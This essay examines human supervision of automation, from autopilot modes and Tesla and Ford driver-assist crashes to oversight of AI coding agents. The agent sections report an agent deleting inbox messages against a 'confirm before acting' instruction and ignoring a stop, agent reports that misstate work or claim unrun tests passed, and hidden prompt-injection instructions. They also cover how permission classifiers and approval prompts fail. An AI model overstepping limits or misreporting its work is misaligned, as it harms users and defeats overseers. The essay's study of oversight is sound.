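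Manual flying also changes what pilots watch. When the pilots Jarvis studied flew by hand, they looked more at the attitude indicator but less at the navigation display. So although periods of manual flying can keep a pilot's skills fresh and make a hidden imbalance easier to feel, they don't help the pilot monitor every display.

Employers can shorten watches instead. Breaks helped Mackworth's observers, but airport screeners did no better with shorter sessions, so the benefit depends on the job. Shorter watches also require more handovers, and each time the person taking over has to learn the current configuration and may inherit a colleague's mistake about it.

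Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does according to the person's state or the situation. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested two opposite versions with 31 drivers in a simulator. The car held a constant speed on an empty road, and the drivers sometimes had to change a CD. In the "backup" version, the driver steered until an eye tracker detected that they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then the car took over. In the "forced" version, the car steered until the driver looked away, then handed the steering back.

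| Version | Who steered when the driver was watching | Who steered when the driver looked away | Median largest distance from lane centre | Drivers who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Driver | Driver | 2.49 metres | 8 |
| Backup | Driver | Car | 1.67 metres | 22 |
| Forced | Car | Driver | 3.14 metres | 1 |

With the backup, drivers had the smallest maximum deviation from the lane centre and rated their workload lowest. The forced version resembles a safeguard that withdraws automation from an inattentive driver. Maximum deviations with it were significantly larger than with the backup, though not clearly larger than in manual driving. This suggests that a lockout should wait until the driver is watching again, as Tesla's does by steering while the car slows down.

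The backup had drawbacks too. Drivers looked away more when they had it. It also created a new opportunity for mode confusion, since every takeover was an indirect mode change caused by the driver looking away. A coloured bar on the dashboard showed who was steering, but a driver looking at the CD player could not see it. After the driver had watched the road for a total of about 4.5 seconds, the car handed the steering back, and the bar gave only 1.4 seconds' notice. A driver who missed the notice could believe the car was still steering.

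Cabrall and colleagues discuss this risk but did not measure how often it happened. They suggest that drivers might not need to know about a backup, just as they rarely know when electronic stability control is helping them. That seems reasonable for small corrections that work reliably, but harder to justify for a system that steers for several seconds and, unlike the automation in this experiment, might fail.

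### Training and call-outs

Boeing's Mode Awareness Program aimed to give pilots a "simple but complete" mental model. In his 2000 presentation, Mumaw said that courses for computerised cockpits mostly taught pilots how to use the automation, and didn't teach them enough about why it behaves as it does or when to use each mode. Airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job, where they got little feedback and had no teacher.

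Boeing's proposed training materials started from a task, such as descending early. They explained the choices and likely traps, then linked these to the modes involved and the principles behind them. Pilots would practise on a desktop simulator and discuss what had happened. Boeing had yet to test whether the materials improved performance.

In Feary and colleagues' MD-11 experiment, a controlled test of a similar idea, one group took a course but kept the standard display. That group did somewhat better than untrained pilots at predicting labels and describing the current situation, but not at describing what would happen next. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a short course can improve some parts of mode awareness.

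People who understand a system can also stop paying attention to it. The Tesla drivers had half an hour of instruction in a parked car and an hour of training on the road, and they still learned to look away between reminders. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either BlueCruise crash. It argues that drivers keep revising their mental models as they use the system, and come to trust the automation after many uneventful miles. A course that explains rare failures has to counter that trust, so pilots and drivers probably need to practise with failures as well as hear about them.

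Spoken call-outs make monitoring more deliberate. One pilot reads a new mode aloud and the other checks it, so both have a reason to look and a chance to disagree. On Asiana flight 214, calling out the change to "flight level change" mode might have prompted the other pilots to check the autothrottle.

But a call-out helps only if somebody listens. The unanswered calls at Hyannis suggest that a procedure should require a reply and specify what to do if none comes. A flight can include dozens of mode changes, and pilots may start to recite the labels without thinking, as Bainbridge's plant operators did with their readings. Limiting calls to changes that the pilots did not command would reduce the number of calls, but the pilots would first have to notice those changes. And two pilots who both wrongly think HOLD protects their airspeed can call out the mode correctly without discovering their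 mistake.

### Making a missed message survivable

Even a well-trained crew will miss some messages, so a system can also have a *safe fallback state*, a condition that it enters when something goes wrong and that remains reasonably safe if nobody responds. The Tesla that slows down for an unresponsive driver is moving toward such a state.

But stopping in a traffic lane is only relatively safe. The vehicles that the two Fords hit were also stationary in traffic lanes at night. Pulling onto the shoulder would be a better fallback, but it would require more capable automation. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. Near Darwin, the autopilot's basic modes kept the Embraer under control but no longer guided it along the approach.

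A fallback should also be hard to mistake for normal operation. If the *Royal Majesty*'s console had stopped showing positions when the receiver switched to dead reckoning, the officers would have lost a rough estimate but would have known to find their position another way.

Designers can also give people more time to react by lowering the vehicle's speed, though this makes the journey slower. A car travels 100 metres in 3.1 seconds at 72 mph and in 5.0 seconds at 45 mph. At the higher speed, it also has about 2.6 times as much kinetic energy, which it must lose to stop. The NTSB concluded that if the driver in Philadelphia had kept to 45 mph, the car's collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to warn her sooner or make the crash less severe.

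An automatic backup does not always solve the problem. The Fords' emergency braking probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed either. Backups protect people best when they do not fail in the same conditions as the main system.

### Full automation or none?

Norman wanted tasks to be either fully automated or left to people, which would remove the need for a supervisor. Driverless taxis provide the best recent evidence for full automation. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that, per mile, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police than human drivers did in the same areas and years. They also rear-ended other vehicles, as both Fords did, 91% less often.

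The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which of Waymo's incidents a reasonable person would have reported, so the comparison is inexact, but the difference is large. The finding applies only to the driverless cars they studied. A carmaker could not get the same result by telling the owners of partly automated cars to stop watching, because those cars still need a driver to handle what the automation cannot. Bainbridge's objection also applies to automating one task at a time, since people would keep the hardest tasks and get less practice.

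The argument for leaving a task manual is that a person who must be ready to take over at any moment might as well be doing it. Automation can then stay in the background, as emergency braking does. The objection is that people also make mistakes when they work by hand, and they would lose the automation's help. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, some Tesla drivers said that Autopilot let them pay more attention to surrounding traffic. They may be wrong, since the drivers in the month-long study looked away from the road more as they got used to Autopilot. But any driver who did watch traffic more closely with Autopilot would lose that benefit by going back to manual driving.

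Some jobs can't yet be left entirely to people or entirely to automation. Patriot crews, for example, have too little time to work by hand against ballistic missiles, but they can't safely leave every decision to the computer.

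## Does the approach work for AI agents?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by choosing and using software tools, for example to edit files, run commands or send email. Overseeing an agent is a form of supervisory control. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's framework for supervisory control to study how experienced developers work with coding agents. But people who supervise agents don't have training comparable to a pilot's, and an agent's configuration is harder to display than an autopilot's.

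### What an agent's configuration includes

| Part | Example | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which of a company's models does the work | The user picks another, or the company changes the default |
| Instructions | "Fix the login page but leave the database alone" | The user adds or corrects something |
| Tools | A web browser, email, a payment service | The agent finds new ones while it works |
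| Permissions | May edit files in one folder | The user clicks "don't ask again" |
| Level of autonomy | Asks before each action | The software switches between asking and not asking |
| Accumulated context | Everything the agent has read and done so far | Every step adds to it, and a reset erases some of it |

A typical airliner has about 25 modes, and engineers can list them all. An agent's permission modes are just as easy to list, but its instructions and context are free text. Even if a screen showed every setting and the whole context, the supervisor still might not know what the agent would do next.

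One reason is that Heymann and Degani's method depends on a fixed rule leading from one state to the next, and an agent has no such rule. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, and the software often chooses among them at random, so the same configuration can produce different actions. The uncertainty grows with the length of the task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed real coding sessions with a median of 59 actions. If a supervisor had a 99% chance of predicting each action correctly, and the errors were independent, the chance of predicting all 59 would be 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%.

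Another reason is that an agent may not follow its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Software can enforce a permission by refusing to run a command, but the model has to interpret an instruction along with everything else in its context, including web pages and emails in which an attacker may have hidden other instructions. A display reading "confirms before acting" would have reported this agent's instructions correctly but misled its owner about what it would do.

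### Action, reasoning and outcome

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a three-level model of what an agent should tell its supervisor. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is the outcome it projects, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty. These levels correspond closely to Wiener's what, why and what next.

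The levels don't have to build on one another. Someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to always increase trust, since a supervisor who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They also expected extra information to add to the supervisor's workload.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested the model with 45 college students, who watched a simulated robot vehicle travel with an infantry squad. One group of 15 saw only the current condition of the robot's battery, sensors, communications and mechanical parts. A second group also saw the zones that affected the robot, such as rough terrain or possible shelling. The third group saw all of this plus the robot's predicted condition at the end of the route and which hazards were uncertain.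 The researchers stopped the simulation repeatedly to ask questions.

| Question | Status only | With reasoning | With reasoning and projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource is of least concern? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| When did the status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

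The last row mostly reflects the fact that the first group had no hazard zones to look at, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison. On the other four questions, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. A combined test found some effect of the display, but no two groups differed significantly on any single question. Trust rose during the experiment only in the second group. When asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 people in the third group named the current status and nobody named the predicted status.

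With 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants were also never asked what would happen next, which the third display was meant to show.

*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) reviews two later experiments in which more information did help. An agent recommended one of two plans for sending unmanned vehicles to protect a base. In three of every eight trials, information that had not reached the agent made the other plan better. People made better choices when they could see the agent's reasoning, and in the second experiment they improved further when the display also showed what the agent was uncertain about and why. These people had to make a decision in every trial, as did the radiologists reading mammograms but not the students watching the robot.

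### What current agents show

Today's agents show users much of this information. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for web tasks, shows an editable plan, then a running list of actions with reasons, a live view of the browser and a final summary. It asks for approval before irreversible actions. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask a person to confirm an action or let the person change its details first, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

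Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has several permission modes. It asks before acting in manual mode but not in bypass mode. In auto mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August.

Two traps from Leveson's list reappear in Claude Code. One is the indirect mode change. Claude Code goes back to manual approvals if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The other is inconsistent behaviour. Users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a rule that allows any Python program in effect allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who leaves auto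 mode to watch the agent more closely may therefore expect to approve every command, while an old rule lets many of them run without a prompt.

### How often people approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure proves little because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful person would also approve. The company therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

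Anthropic was defending a new default, and it left out of its comparison how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a person is a useful second check. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

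People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent doing everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one by one, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

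The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group that wrote them blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% in the group that decided on each action individually. The 35 people in the rules group wrote four rules each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which put off most of the decisions until later. Of the 245 excessive actions this group faced, 148 went through, including 133 that they had personally approved.

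The gap between 60% and 13.6% may come partly from how common the bad actions were. They made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment, but Anthropic's testers saw one bad action among many ordinary prompts. People who expect few signals report fewer of them, as happens on long watches. The people and tasks also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation. It is still a reason to distrust any test of oversight with many more bad actions than real work has.

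Professionals admit to skimming AI agents' permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others. About 48% of those asked said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Such approval fatigue is closely related to alarm fatigue. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have called approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

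Developers who carefully review the code their agents write may still approve the agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not significant. Reviewing the code is not enough because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in it. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either, as developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% versus 43%). Heavier use of agents did not explain this difference.

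### When people interrupt

People pay more attention to the overall direction of an agent's work than to individual permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or was changing more than the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

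Users seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their Claude Code sessions. More experienced users did this more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned to watch the work instead of answering approval prompts. They may also give the agent harder tasks, so the more frequent interruptions don't show that they catch a larger share of its mistakes.

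### Do summaries help people catch errors?

An interruption is useful only if the supervisor has noticed the error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use Magentic-UI. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

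The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In a test with 12 people, the new interface helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the original interface. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. This is a problem for the second level of the Army's model, because showing people an agent's reasoning can inform them but can also persuade them to accept a wrong answer.

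*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a better result. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced. They got 93% right with a new display and 80% with a standard dashboard. The two studies are compatible because a good display can help people find out what an agent did without giving them the knowledge they may need to judge whether the result is correct.

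### Can an agent's account of itself be trusted?

A flight mode annunciator gets its labels from the system it describes, so a pilot can normally assume they are true. A language model generates an agent's summary, and nothing forces the summary to match what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' summaries in 5,851 sessions with the commands that the surrounding software had logged.

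The final reports referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. It is more worrying that the reports tended to drift toward the plan when the agent had not followed it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the steps in the report, plan and log into types, such as reading, writing and running a command, and calculated

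drift = (share of the report's steps found in order in the plan) − (share found in order in the log)

Suppose a report implies that the agent wrote some code and then ran a test. If the plan included both steps but the log shows only the writing, the report scores 1 against the plan and 0.5 against the log, so the drift is 0.5. The drift was above zero in 39% of sessions, so most reports did not favour the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. A supervisor who relies on the report is therefore most likely to miss large departures from the plan.

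In some reports, the agent also claimed results that it had not checked. In one, it said that all tests had passed, although the log showed no test being run. The study does not reliably show how common this is, because the AI model used to check the claims agreed poorly with a human reader and was too lenient. A supervisor's display could still mark every claim of success that has no matching check in the log.

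An agent's explanation of its reasoning raises the same doubt. Research cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. This problem could not arise in the Army's experiment because the researchers had scripted the robot's reasons.

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own account. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) reports that tools for translating this activity into text already inform the company's monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, the log is better evidence of what an agent did, though it doesn't show why.

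### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes this kind of feedback a legal duty for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them remain aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much.

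An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only writes code would not usually count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would.

Like the FAA's rule on mode indications, Article 14 concerns what the design makes possible and doesn't set a share of errors that overseers have to catch. The requirement on over-reliance also seems weak, because in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew about the risks did not approve actions more carefully.

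### Workable or nominal?

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that oversight of a running agent needs a limit on its authority, a checkpoint suited to the risk, an independent basis for judgement and the power to stop it. A permission prompt can provide the limit, the checkpoint and the power to stop, but it usually gives the person no independent basis for judgement, because they see little beyond the command and the agent's own explanation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after doing something irreversible.

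The argument that oversight can work rests on the other things supervisors do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. They can keep the agent in an isolated workspace and use backups to undo its mistakes. They often reject its plans. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve several kinds of dangerous action. This is only a correlation, but a diff does let people check the agent's changes without relying on its own account of them.

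Those who consider oversight nominal can answer that the work is growing faster than people's capacity to review it. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Approving a plan is also a weaker safeguard than it appears, since the agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps. Many of these departures were probably sensible, because they did not predict whether a developer later had to correct the code, but a supervisor who approved only the plan had not agreed to them.

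The evidence supports pessimism about routine approval prompts, at least for rare and dangerous commands. It is more encouraging for decisions about goals and plans, where people regularly disagree with the agent and change what it does. This suggests asking people fewer, larger questions and letting software, such as a classifier, enforce limits in between. But someone then has to supervise the classifier too, and a user who has seen it work for months will have little reason to check it.

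Companies could also measure whether their own overseers notice problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends testing the quality of oversight, and Anthropic's experiment provides a method. An employer could occasionally show staff a dangerous-looking request that would do nothing if they approved it, much as airports insert simulated weapons into X-ray images. These drills would also make bad requests less rare, which might make people more likely to catch real ones.
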